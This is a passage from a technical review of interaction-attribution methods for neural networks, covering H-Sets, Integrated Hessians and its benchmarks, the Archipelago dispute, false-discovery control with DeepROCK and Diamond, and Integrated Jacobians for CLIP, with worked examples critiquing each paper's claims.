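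Taylor-mode differentiation computes first and second derivatives together in a single forward pass. It tracks how a small movement of the input changes each layer's output, including the slope and curvature of that change. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues, 2025) makes this faster for sums of second derivatives by carrying only the sum of the curvature terms through the network, instead of carrying a separate term for each direction and adding them at the end.

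They tested it on the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for a 5-layer network with 50 inputs. Their version took 0.33 milliseconds per input, compared with 0.60 for ordinary Taylor mode and 0.61 for the standard method based on Hessian-vector products. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) had already shown that an earlier fast method for this sum works the same way.

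These gains don't carry over to a full interaction table, which needs every entry separately. They could help with a more modest question: how much of the output change comes from interactions in total? The sum of all main-effect entries in Integrated Hessians needs only gradients and the sum

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

at each path point. This is a weighted sum of diagonal entries, which the faster method handles. By completeness, whatever the main effects leave of the output change is the sum of all interaction entries. For x₁x₂ at the all-ones input, the main effects add up to 1/2, so the interactions do too. The total can hide strong interactions of opposite sign, however, and it doesn't identify the pairs. For an image, the more effective way to save work is to compute fewer rows.

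### How H-Sets finds its groups

Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues took this approach in *H-Sets*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Their method uses second derivatives only to find groups of interacting features, then scores the groups with a first-order method. It computes the second derivatives only at the image itself, so it doesn't need Hessians along a path. An earlier version, *Hessian Sets*, handled only pairs and had preliminary results on a small image dataset.

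The search works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network.
2. Compute IG scores and take the highest-scoring feature in an unused region as the seed.
3. Compute the seed's row of the Hessian. Add the features whose entries exceed a threshold, 0.5 by default, until the set reaches its maximum size.
4. If the set is not full, repeat step 3 with the newly added features as seeds.
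5. Start the next set in another region, and stop after five sets.

H-Sets limits each set to 2,000 features for ImageNet (everyday photographs) and 3,000 for CUB (bird photographs). Five sets of 2,000 features need at most about 10,000 rows of the Hessian, and only five if the first row computed for each set fills it. A full Integrated Hessians table with 50 path points takes 7.5 million Hessian-vector products.

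Mehrotra and colleagues justify growing sets from pairs by noting that when a group of features interacts, every smaller group within it does too. But a set grown this way may be only a chain of interacting pairs, with no joint interaction among all its features. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, for example, x₂ interacts with both other features, so a search from x₂ puts all three in one set, although x₁ and x₃ don't interact.

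The search also shares the input Hessian's weaknesses. Mehrotra and colleagues don't use second derivatives as scores because they vanish where the output has levelled off. But the search still uses them to build sets, so a pair with a near-zero entry never enters one. For the hinge max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) at (1, 1), the mixed partial under their smooth substitute for ReLU is about 0.008, far below the threshold. The search would find the pair only if x₁ + x₂ were within about 0.12 of 1.5.

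As written, the method also ignores large negative entries, because it keeps only those above 0.5. It would find the interaction in x₁x₂, whose mixed partial is 1, but miss the one in x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, whose mixed partial is −1. Thresholding the absolute value would fix this.

As Mehrotra and colleagues print it, the substitute for ReLU still has a kink, because its slope rises to 1 just below zero, drops to 0 and then rises to 1 again. Away from the kink, its second derivative is a single bump centred on zero, like that of SoftPlus, but with an area of 2 instead of 1. These flaws probably matter little for a threshold test, but they would distort scores computed from the Hessian.

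### How H-Sets scores a group

The scoring step adapts Integrated Directional Gradients, a method for text, to images. For a subset T of a group, define a direction vector a that equals xᵢ − x′ᵢ for features in T and 0 for the rest, and divide it by its length to get â. The score of the subset is the average size of the slope in that direction, along the line from a black image to the input:

IDG(T) = ∫₀¹ |∇f(x′ + α(x − x′)) · â| dα

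The group's score is the sum of IDG(T) over randomly drawn subsets T of the group. Mehrotra and colleagues typically use 50 to 100 subsets and as many path points. Their pseudocode computes a new gradient for each subset at each path point, but the gradient doesn't depend on the subset, so one gradient per path point would be enough for all the groups.

Without the absolute value and the division by length, IDG(T) would be the sum of the IG scores in T. Like IG, the method can therefore fail to distinguish functions with different interactions. The three functions with equal IG scores but different interactions, x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, also have equal IDG scores. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each single feature scores 0.5 and the pair scores 0.71.

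Mehrotra and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that isolates the joint effect of a group. For two features, with outputs measured from the baseline, the dividend is the discrete interaction. But the dividend subtracts the contributions of smaller groups, while the scoring formula adds them, so the score is better understood as the size of a group's overall effect. Only the search for the groups uses interactions. The supplement to *H-Sets* wrongly says the scores come strictly from second derivatives.

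Mehrotra and colleagues claim a weaker form of completeness than that of Integrated Hessians: the scores of all the sets sum to at most f(x) − f(x′), with equality if the sampled subsets fully cover the difference between input and baseline. Even this doesn't hold in general. For x₁x₂, the output changes by 1, but one pass over the subsets gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.71, and the sum grows with every further sample. Averaging would not fix this, because the scores can't be negative. For x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), the output doesn't change, but both single features score 1. The absolute value also breaks linearity, which they list among the method's properties, since reversing the sign of a model's output leaves every score the same. The scores can therefore be used to rank groups within an image, but not to divide the prediction among them.

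### Results on ImageNet and CUB

Mehrotra and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. Their main metric, ROAD, removes the highest-scoring pixels first, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and measures the average drop in the network's output for the predicted class. A higher value means that the pixels the explanation scored highest mattered more to that output.

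The H-Sets paper compares H-Sets with IG and four interaction-based methods: Archipelago, MoXI, CAFO and CASO. Archipelago combines ArchDetect with a score for each group of features. MoXI adds image patches one by one according to how much they raise the network's confidence. CAFO and CASO look for the change to the image that most affects the network's error. CAFO uses first derivatives to do this, and CASO uses second derivatives. H-Sets had the highest ROAD value on all four networks and both datasets. The table leaves out CAFO and CASO, which always scored far below H-Sets. It adds DeepLIFT, which the supplement covers, and H-Sets without segmentation.

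| Dataset and network | IG | Archipelago | MoXI | DeepLIFT | H-Sets without segmentation | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
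| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

DeepLIFT, which needs a single backward pass and ignores interactions, beats H-Sets on two of the ImageNet networks. On CUB, H-Sets leads plain IG by only 0.02 to 0.05. It also takes an average of 16 to 46 seconds per image, against 0.08 to 0.27 for IG. On a second measure of faithfulness, Archipelago beats H-Sets on one ImageNet network, and both CAFO and Archipelago beat it on one CUB network, although Mehrotra and colleagues write that H-Sets won throughout.

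They also report that H-Sets usually gives the sparsest explanations. They measure sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all features have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few features hold all the weight. This result follows almost entirely from the size limit. If five full sets share the weight equally, the index is simply the fraction of the image outside them. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this predicts the reported values closely:

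| Maximum features per set | Fraction of the image outside five full sets | Reported Gini index, ImageNet with MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Any method that kept only the same number of features would look about as sparse.

### What the segmentation contributes

Without segmentation, H-Sets beats IG in four of the eight settings instead of all eight. The drop is largest for ResNet101 on ImageNet, from 0.26 to 0.18, and for DenseNet121 on CUB, from 0.65 to 0.56. In the other settings, the result drops or improves slightly. With Quickshift, an older segmentation method, the values are mostly between those of the two versions. Segmentation therefore accounts for much of the lead over IG on CUB, but for little of it on three of the four ImageNet networks.

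It is unclear how the method uses the regions. Mehrotra and colleagues write that segmentation encourages features to merge within the same region, but the merging step in their pseudocode never uses the regions. There, the regions only ensure that each set starts in a different part of the image.

The choice of seeds matters more than segmentation. Averaged over the eight settings, H-Sets scores 0.49 with IG seeds and segmentation, and 0.45 with IG seeds alone. With random seeds it scores 0.40, with or without segmentation. So part of the method's success comes from IG, which picks out the important pixels before H-Sets computes any second derivatives.

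Mehrotra and colleagues also checked whether segmentation hides a network's reliance on meaningless cues. They used a digit classifier trained on images with a small patch that revealed the label, and H-Sets highlighted the patch instead of the digit. This is reassuring, but the evidence consists of example images, without a measured success rate.

The Hessian's own contribution is unknown. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly changed the results, so its exact value isn't important. A more informative test would keep the segmentation and the IG seeds but fill each set with the seed's neighbours, or with the region's highest IG scores. Mehrotra and colleagues don't report such a test or compare their groups with those that Integrated Hessians would find on images small enough for a full table.

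## How Integrated Hessians has been tested

A trained network doesn't come with a list of the interactions it has learned, so a user can't check the table of interactions the method produces against a correct answer. Janizek and colleagues therefore tested Integrated Hessians on artificial data with known interactions. They also applied it to several real models, but outside evidence supports only some of their interpretations of the results.

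### A benchmark with planted interactions

Janizek and colleagues drew ten independent features from a standard Gaussian and chose 20 of the 45 possible pairs at random. The label was the sum of αₖ × g(xᵢ, xⱼ) over the chosen pairs, with random weights αₖ that summed to 1. They used the same function g for all pairs and repeated the experiment with five choices of g: xᵢxⱼ, tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), max(xᵢ, xⱼ) and min(xᵢ, xⱼ). A ReLU network with three layers of 64 units explained over 99% of the variance in the label.

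"Explaining Explanations: Axiomatic Feature Interactions for Deep Networks" compares rankings of feature pairs by adapting Remove and Retrain, a benchmark for feature attributions. The original benchmark deletes the highest-ranked features from each input, trains a new network on the modified data and measures its error. A ranking is considered better if the error rises faster as more features are deleted.

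Deleting features doesn't work as a test of interaction attributions, because it also removes the features' main effects. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, only x₃ and x₄ interact. At the all-ones input, setting x₃ and x₄ to zero lowers the output from 2.1 to 2, while setting x₁ and x₂ to zero lowers it to 0.1, so a method that wrongly picked x₁ and x₂ would look better than one that picked x₃ and x₄.

Janizek and colleagues therefore changed the labels instead of the inputs. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term in the label by random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. No network can predict the noise, so the lowest possible mean squared error rises by the average square of that term. For the label 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.3x₁x₃, removing the first term adds 0.25 to the error and removing the second adds 0.09. The correct order, with the larger term removed first, gives errors of 0.25 and then 0.34,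 while the reverse order gives 0.09 and then 0.34. The researchers trained five new networks after each removal and averaged the results.

For all five functions, Integrated Hessians raised the error faster than four heuristic methods: ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection, the Hessian at the input, and Contextual Decomposition, which splits the activity in each layer into a part due to the chosen features and a remainder. It did about as well as the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index, which take far longer to compute. Neural Interaction Detection was at a disadvantage because it produces one ranking for the whole dataset, while the other methods rank the pairs separately for each input.

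### What the benchmark can show

For the product, if the network had learned the label exactly, Integrated Hessians with a zero baseline would give a pair the entry αxᵢxⱼ/4. This is a quarter of the term that the noise would destroy, so the ranking would be the best possible for every input. The Shapley-Taylor score would be αxᵢxⱼ, which gives the same ranking.

The Hessian at the input is always α, even when xᵢ is almost zero and the term contributes almost nothing. ArchDetect, in the formula that both papers give, divides the discrete interaction by the two features' changes and then squares it, which gives α². Without this division, it would rank the pairs exactly as Integrated Hessians does, and Tsang and colleagues in effect omit the division in their own text and image experiments. For products, the advantage of Integrated Hessians over these two methods may therefore come from multiplying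 by the features' changes rather than from integrating along a path.

The other four functions contain main effects as well as interactions. When both features are 0.3, tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ) is 0.54, but its discrete interaction from a zero baseline is −0.05. The noise destroys the whole term, so a method can do well by finding pairs with large terms, even if the features in those pairs interact weakly.

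The benchmark also uses only the order of the scores, so a method that halved every interaction would get the same result. This means it can't detect the share of an interaction that Integrated Hessians moves into the main effects. It has no three-way terms, so it doesn't test how a method divides them among pairs. Its conditions are also unusually favourable, with ten independent features and an almost perfect network. The false interactions that Finkelstein and colleagues found in DNA models came partly from networks that had fitted their data imperfectly.

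Janizek and colleagues don't report the sharpness of the SoftPlus that replaced ReLU, although the Hessian at the input depends heavily on it. Their error plot for tanh runs up to 12, but a sum of tanh terms whose weights sum to 1 can't exceed 1, so the plotted labels must have had a different scale. They developed Integrated Hessians, designed the benchmark and ran the competing methods themselves. The results are good evidence that the method can rank pairwise terms in a well-fitted model, but weaker evidence that it does so better than the alternatives.

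### Baselines and randomised networks

Janizek and colleagues repeated the product version of the benchmark with four choices of baseline:

- the smallest observed value of every feature
- one random point within the features' observed ranges
- an average over many such random points
- an average over the training data

Both averages beat both single baselines, and averaging over the training data did best.

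The single baselines were poor choices for this data. If the baseline is the smallest observed value of each feature, and that value is −3, an input with xᵢ = xⱼ = 0 gets an interaction entry of α × 3 × 3/4 = 2.25α, although the planted term is zero there. The test did not include the obvious single baseline, the average input, which is zero for these features. For a product of independent features, averaging over baselines from the training data gives αxᵢxⱼ/4, the same entry as a zero baseline. The experiment therefore shows that a badly placed baseline does harm, but it does not show that averaging over many baselines is better than using one good one.

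They also ran two randomisation checks, which test whether the scores depend on what the network has learned. The label was a weighted sum of the ten pairwise products of five features, with coefficients between 1 and 10 in absolute value. They compared the interactions in a trained network with those in a network with random weights and in one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0 in both comparisons.

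A method that failed this test would be useless, since its scores would reflect something other than the learned function. But even random numbers would pass, because they don't correlate with anything.

### Film reviews

Janizek and colleagues trained DistilBERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared it with a small convolutional network trained from scratch. DistilBERT reached 91% accuracy on held-out reviews, and the convolutional network reached 82%. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

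The two predictions confirm that only DistilBERT handled the negation correctly. Janizek and colleagues suggest that such interactions explain why DistilBERT is more accurate overall, but one example sentence can't establish that. The tables' colour scale runs to 0.4 for DistilBERT but only to 0.0015 for the convolutional network, so the convolutional network's measured interactions contribute almost nothing to its prediction. Its max-pooling layer may hide larger interactions.

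In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the word "painfully" has a negative attribution but a positive interaction with "funny". This is a sensible reading of the phrase, though Janizek and colleagues don't test it by removing the words and comparing the outputs.

Janizek and colleagues' best-supported finding about language concerns repeated criticism. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", each adjective interacts negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interact positively with one another. They attribute this to saturation, in which each extra adjective matters less because the output can become only so negative. The model's outputs support this without any interaction scores. Its confidence that the phrase is negative is 0.9981 with one adjective and 0.9984 with four. The log-odds, the raw score behind this probability, rise only from 6.26 to 6.44, so the levelling off isn't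 just a result of converting the score to a probability.

Other interactions are harder to explain. The words "a" and "good" interact negatively in a positive review, and "this" and "english" interact positively in a negative one. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the cause may be too little training data, a bias towards English films, or effects of more than two words, but they don't test these explanations. Readers can easily accept the scores they expect and attribute the rest to flaws in the model, so examples like these are weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

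### Drug pairs and other tabular data

The most ambitious test of Integrated Hessians was on a model of drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Each of the 12,362 samples recorded how one patient's cancer cells responded to a pair of drugs. The model's 1,235 inputs described which of 46 drugs were present, which molecules they targeted, and the activity of 1,077 groups of genes.

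The presence of the drug Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its attribution varied between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed some of this variation to the other drug in the pair, and Janizek and colleagues report a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin. The strength of this interaction is doubtful, because the interaction scores in their plots are at most about 0.0025 in magnitude, while the attributions to Venetoclax reach about 0.15. Part of the interaction could be attributed to the separate features for the drugs' targets.

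To check the result, they used measurements of each drug alone, which the model had never received. The combination index compares the doses that kill half of the cells when the drugs are given together and separately:

CI = (dose of a in the combination / dose of a alone) + (dose of b in the combination / dose of b alone)

A value below 1 means the drugs reinforce each other, and a value above 1 means they hinder each other. Janizek and colleagues divided the samples with Venetoclax and Artemisinin into these two groups. The interaction scores were higher in the group where the drugs reinforced each other (p = 2.31 × 10⁻⁴).

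This confirms that the scores contain some information about how the pair's effect differs between patients. It doesn't show that the drugs hinder each other on average, because the test only compares patients' samples for the same pair. The check also isn't fully independent of the model. The doses in the combination appear in both numerators of the index, and the model was trained to predict the response to the combination, so only the denominators are new. They report the test for only one pair. They also found more negative interactions in patients whose cancer-related genes were more active. This is a plausible hypothesis, but it hasn't been checked against outside evidence.

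A test on a model that separates pulsars from radio interference confirms the method more clearly. With Integrated Hessians averaged over baselines, the positive interaction between two signal statistics was strongest when the first was between 0 and 2. A plot of the training data shows that the second statistic helps to separate pulsars from interference in this range.

The heart disease model is less convincing. It had a negative interaction between being female and having calcium deposits in the coronary arteries, which Janizek and colleagues link to a known difference in how heart disease appears in women. But they trained the model on only 238 patients, and it predicted a higher risk for patients without chest pain than for patients with typical heart-related chest pain. They suspect the chest pain result comes from encoding problems or bias in the data, either of which could also have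 produced the interaction with sex.

### The dispute with Archipelago

Tsang and colleagues compared Integrated Hessians with their own system, Archipelago, and came to a much less favourable conclusion. Archipelago has a detection step and an attribution step. ArchDetect ranks the pairs by their squared discrete interactions, averaged over two settings of the other features, and merges overlapping pairs into separate groups. ArchAttribute then scores a group I by switching on only its features:

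φ(I) = f(only the features in I on) − f(baseline)

For "not very bad", the score of the group "very bad" is the effect of these two words without "not".

Tsang and colleagues tested interaction detection on functions of 40 features. They measured it by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. They tested attribution on BERT, the larger language model from which DistilBERT derives, by correlating each method's scores for phrases with human sentiment ratings. They used only the highest and lowest 10% of these scores.

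| Method | AUC, sums of products | AUC, ANDs of 20 features | Correlation with phrase ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.0 | not applicable | 0.128 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.286 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients | not tested | not tested | 0.737 |
| Archipelago | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.836 |

The detection results don't count against Integrated Hessians, which ranked the pairs perfectly on the one function it could handle. The method doesn't apply to the ANDs, because they jump between two values and have no useful derivatives. Tsang and colleagues also chose these functions to suit the two settings that ArchDetect examines.

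Shapley-Taylor's result of 0.50 is due more to sampling than to the index. By the formula for ANDs, the exact index gives every interacting pair at least 0.01 and every other pair 0, so it ranks the pairs perfectly. But in an AND of 20 features, a random order reveals a pair's interaction only if those two features are the last two of the 20 to be turned on. This happens in 1 of 190 orders, so a small sample will usually miss the interaction.

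The phrase ratings present a different problem because they measure a phrase's total sentiment. An interaction score leaves out the words' separate effects and can be positive for two negative words, as in the saturation example. All three interaction scores therefore did badly, while the sum of plain IG scores, which doesn't separate out interactions, did well. This shows that an interaction score alone is a poor measure of a phrase's sentiment, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

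A fairer test would add up all the entries of Integrated Hessians within a phrase, including the main effects. This sum would also satisfy the axiom that Tsang and colleagues call set attribution. If a function is a sum of parts with no features in common, such as x₁x₂ + x₃, the axiom requires the group of x₁ and x₂ to receive the value of x₁x₂. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists Integrated Hessians as violating this axiom. The pair's interaction alone does, because part of x₁x₂ goes to the main effects, but the four entries for x₁ and x₂ add up to exactly x₁x₂ with a zero baseline. Tsang and colleagues allow IG to satisfy the axiom in the same way, by adding its scores within each group.

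Janizek and colleagues argue in reply that a group's total effect is not an interaction. To support this, they prove that ArchAttribute equals the group Shapley value if the group doesn't interact with any feature outside it. The group Shapley value treats the group as a single player and averages its effect over different settings of the other features. Without outside interactions, the effect is the same in every setting, so any average equals the effect when all other features are off, which is what ArchAttribute measures.

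This assumption can fail in practice. Tsang and colleagues keep only the three to five strongest pairs for their visualisations, so some interactions may remain between groups. Suppose x₁x₂x₃ is split into the group {x₁, x₂} and the single feature x₃. At the all-ones input, ArchAttribute gives both parts 0 because neither changes the output alone, while the group Shapley value gives each part 1/2. The ArchAttribute scores also fail completeness, since they sum to 0 while the output changes by 1.

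The reply is still right that ArchAttribute measures a group's contribution rather than the interaction between its features. It gives the pair a score of 1 for each of x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, although the discrete interactions are 1, −1 and 0. *H-Sets* also describes the score as a group's isolated contribution. Archipelago therefore suits a user who wants to know what a phrase contributes, while Integrated Hessians suits one who wants to know how its words affect each other. Neither side's experiments show which method detects interactions better in real networks.

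### Controlling false discoveries

Even if a ranking puts the true interactions first, a user still needs to know how far down the list to trust it. Two related papers test Hessian-based scores on this point, and neither shares an author with the paper that introduced Integrated Hessians.

*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are false. It gives each feature a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but adds no information about the label. The network trains on both the real features and the knockoffs. Any interaction that involves a knockoff must be false, so the number of such pairs with high scores indicates how many high-scoring pairs of real features are false.

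The estimated number of false discoveries is the number of high-scoring pairs with at least one knockoff, minus twice the number with two. For example, if 100 real pairs and 30 pairs with at least one knockoff score above the threshold, and 5 of those 30 have two knockoffs, the estimate is 30 − 2 × 5 = 20, or 20% of the real pairs. The subtraction is necessary because a pair of irrelevant features has three knockoff versions, while a pair with one relevant feature has only one false version to count.

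The test used ten simulated functions with 30 features, of which only ten affected the label. The functions mixed curved main effects with interactions of two or more features, which made them harder than the 2021 benchmark. One interaction score came from the network's weights, and the other followed Integrated Hessians. The printed formula for the second score omits the factor αβ, so it gives more weight to points near the baseline than Integrated Hessians does.

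Both scores ranked the true interactions well, but their false discovery rates exceeded the 20% limit. Pairs of individually important features tended to score high even when they didn't interact. To correct for this, DeepROCK divides the size of each pair's score by the square root of the product of its two features' attributions. This brought the rates well below the limit with little change in the ranking. After the correction, the Hessian-based score consistently found more of the true interactions than the weight-based one.

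The successor, Diamond, presented by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, works with more types of model and uses a more flexible correction. It predicts each pair's score from the two features' individual importance and keeps only the part of the score that the prediction doesn't explain. Nagai and colleagues name Diamond as one way to separate interactions from additive effects. On the same ten functions, Expected Hessians without the correction again failed to keep false discoveries below 20%. With the correction, both Expected Hessians and Integrated Hessians stayed within the limit and still found a reasonable share of the true interactions. Three other ways of estimating the error rate, including two based on shuffled data, failed.

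Integrated Hessians is defined so that an additive function gets interaction entries of exactly zero, however important its features are. Chen and colleagues argue that existing scores favour pairs of important features instead of measuring real interactions, which is wrong as a description of this definition. But a trained network is never exactly additive, and its false interactions tend to be largest between features with large individual effects, as Finkelstein and colleagues found in their DNA models. A high score may therefore accurately reflect an interaction in the network that does not exist in the data.

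Two problems complicate the Diamond results. First, the printed formula for Expected Hessians adds signed scores over all inputs and baselines. For a product of two independent features, these scores cancel to zero on average, so anyone who implements the formula should take absolute values before adding. Second, the convolutional network found few interactions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to using an image architecture for tabular data. But the network uses ReLU and max pooling, and they mention no smooth replacement, so missing second derivatives could also be responsible.

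Both papers used real data on the activity of enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch genes on, in fruit fly embryos. With the Hessian-based score and a 10% limit, DeepROCK reported 14 interactions between proteins that bind to the DNA. Seven were on a list of well-established interactions, and a database of experiments supported four more. Three of Diamond's top five interactions were on the list when it used a standard network, and all five were when it used a transformer. Two of the alternative methods had no listed interactions in their top five.

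Both papers explain some of the unsupported pairs by indirect links, where A and C may score high because each interacts with B. This is possible, but enough indirect links could explain almost any pair, so these cases shouldn't count as successes.

The papers also used a health survey of 14,407 Americans to look for interactions between risk factors for death. DeepROCK's paper finds support in the medical literature for 10 of the 12 interactions from its Hessian-based score, while Diamond's finds direct support for only 3 of its top 10. The two analyses prepared the data differently, but the gap also shows how much these counts depend on what is accepted as support. The simulations are better evidence because their correct answers are known.

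## Integrated Jacobians: interactions between an image and its caption

Some models, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, score how well two inputs match. CLIP's inputs are an image and a caption. Its image encoder is a neural network that turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A separate text encoder turns the caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both embeddings to length 1, then computes their inner product by multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the products. The inner product is high when the caption fits the image. This design suits search engines because they can store the embeddings of all their images in advance and encode only the query.

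For an image a and a caption b, the output is

f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b) = Σₖ gₖ(a) × hₖ(b)

where g is the image encoder, h is the text encoder and k runs over the embedding dimensions.

Scores for single features are of little use in explaining such a model, because every term multiplies something from the image by something from the caption. Suppose an image has two features, a₁ and a₂, and a caption has two words, b₁ and b₂. The function a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ matches the first word to the first image feature and the second word to the second, while a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ swaps the matches. At the all-ones input with a zero baseline, IG gives all four features a score of 1/2 in both functions. The scores could show that a dog and a ball both raise the similarity, but not which word matches which object.

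Integrated Jacobians scores every pair of an image feature and a caption feature. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, introduced it for models that compare two sentences using the same encoder for both. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended it to two different encoders and applied it to CLIP. (Moeller is another spelling of Möller.)

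### Two paths and two tables of slopes

Each input needs its own reference, which serves as its baseline. For CLIP, the references are a black image a′ and a caption b′ made of padding. The calculation has three steps:

1. Move along the straight line from a′ to a, and average the slope of each embedding dimension in each image feature: Jᵃₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂gₖ/∂aᵢ (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα
2. Do the same for the caption along its own line: Jᵇₖⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂hₖ/∂bⱼ (b′ + β(b − b′)) dβ
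3. Combine the two tables and multiply by the features' changes: Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ × Jᵇₖⱼ) × (bⱼ − b′ⱼ)

A table of the first derivatives of a function with several outputs is a Jacobian, which gives the method its name.

The product (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × Jᵃₖᵢ is the IG score of image feature i for embedding dimension k. Each entry Aᵢⱼ is therefore the inner product of two lists of IG scores. It is positive if the two features push the embeddings in similar directions and negative if they push them in opposing directions.

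Transformer encoders divide an image into square patches and represent each patch, like each word, by a list of numbers. Summing the attributions over these numbers gives one score for each pair of word and patch. The scores between the word "dog" and all the patches form a heat map of the parts of the image that the model matches to the word.

### What the scores add up to

The completeness of IG holds for each embedding dimension separately, so

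Σᵢ (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × Jᵃₖᵢ = gₖ(a) − gₖ(a′)

and likewise for the caption. Multiplying the two results and summing over k gives the total of the table:

Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = [g(a) − g(a′)] · [h(b) − h(b′)]

Expanding the brackets gives four outputs of the model:

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

This is the discrete interaction between the whole image and the whole caption. Moeller and colleagues prove the same result in the opposite order. They start from the four outputs, write them as a double integral of the mixed partial derivative, and then separate that integral into one integral per encoder.

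The table sums to the similarity f(a, b) only if the three terms with a reference cancel. Möller and colleagues (2023) ensured this by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding. This makes the reference's embedding zero, so all three terms vanish. The subtraction changes the model, so they had to fine-tune it. They also had to drop the scaling to length 1, which is undefined for a vector of zeros. The best adjusted model's rankings of sentence pairs agreed slightly less with those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.859 instead of 0.876.

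Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, restored the scaling, arguing that the numerical integration never quite reaches the reference. This argument has a gap, because scaled embeddings have length 1 however close the path comes to the reference, so they do not approach zero. It is safer to compute the table without scaling and then divide it by the lengths of the two embeddings at the actual inputs. The result sums exactly to the scaled similarity.

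The same paper also applies the method to unmodified text encoders, where the scores are only approximate. The two references are nearly identical strings of padding, so their similarity is close to 1. The other two reference terms were usually small, with 85.8% of them within 0.1 of zero, so the table sums to roughly f(a, b) + 1. For two sentences with a similarity of 0.5, two thirds of that total comes from the references, and nobody knows how this part is distributed over the word pairs.

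Möller and colleagues compared these approximate scores with exact ones from an adjusted model trained the same way. For sentence pairs with a similarity above 0.5, the rank correlation was 0.60 for hidden values in layer ten of the encoder and 0.40 for those in layer nine. The largest scores agreed more closely. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) calls the correlation sufficient, which is fair only for layers close to the output.

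For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues assume that the three reference terms are close to zero. A user can check this by running the model on the three pairs that contain a reference input. If the similarity f(a, b) were 0.30 and the terms were f(a′, b) = 0.15, f(a, b′) = 0.20 and f(a′, b′) = 0.20, the table would sum to only 0.15.

### First derivatives and independent inputs

The mixed partial derivative of an inner product needs no second derivative of either encoder:

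∂²f/∂aᵢ∂bⱼ = Σₖ ∂gₖ/∂aᵢ × ∂hₖ/∂bⱼ

Integrated Jacobians therefore works with ReLU encoders, whereas Integrated Hessians finds no interactions in a ReLU network unless the ReLUs are replaced with a smooth function. For example, max(0, a − 0.5) × max(0, b − 0.5) equals 1/4 at (1, 1). With references of zero, each factor has an average slope of 1/2, so the pair's score is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the whole output. As with IG, the paths must not run along a kink.

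Integrated Jacobians also moves the image and the caption independently, so its two lines cover every combination of α and β. For the product ab at (1, 1), both average slopes are 1 and the pair receives the full output of 1. Integrated Hessians moves both features together along one line, and gives 1/2 to the pair and the rest to the main effects. Integrated Jacobians has no main-effect entries because the effect of changing one input while the other stays at its reference cancels in the four-output sum.

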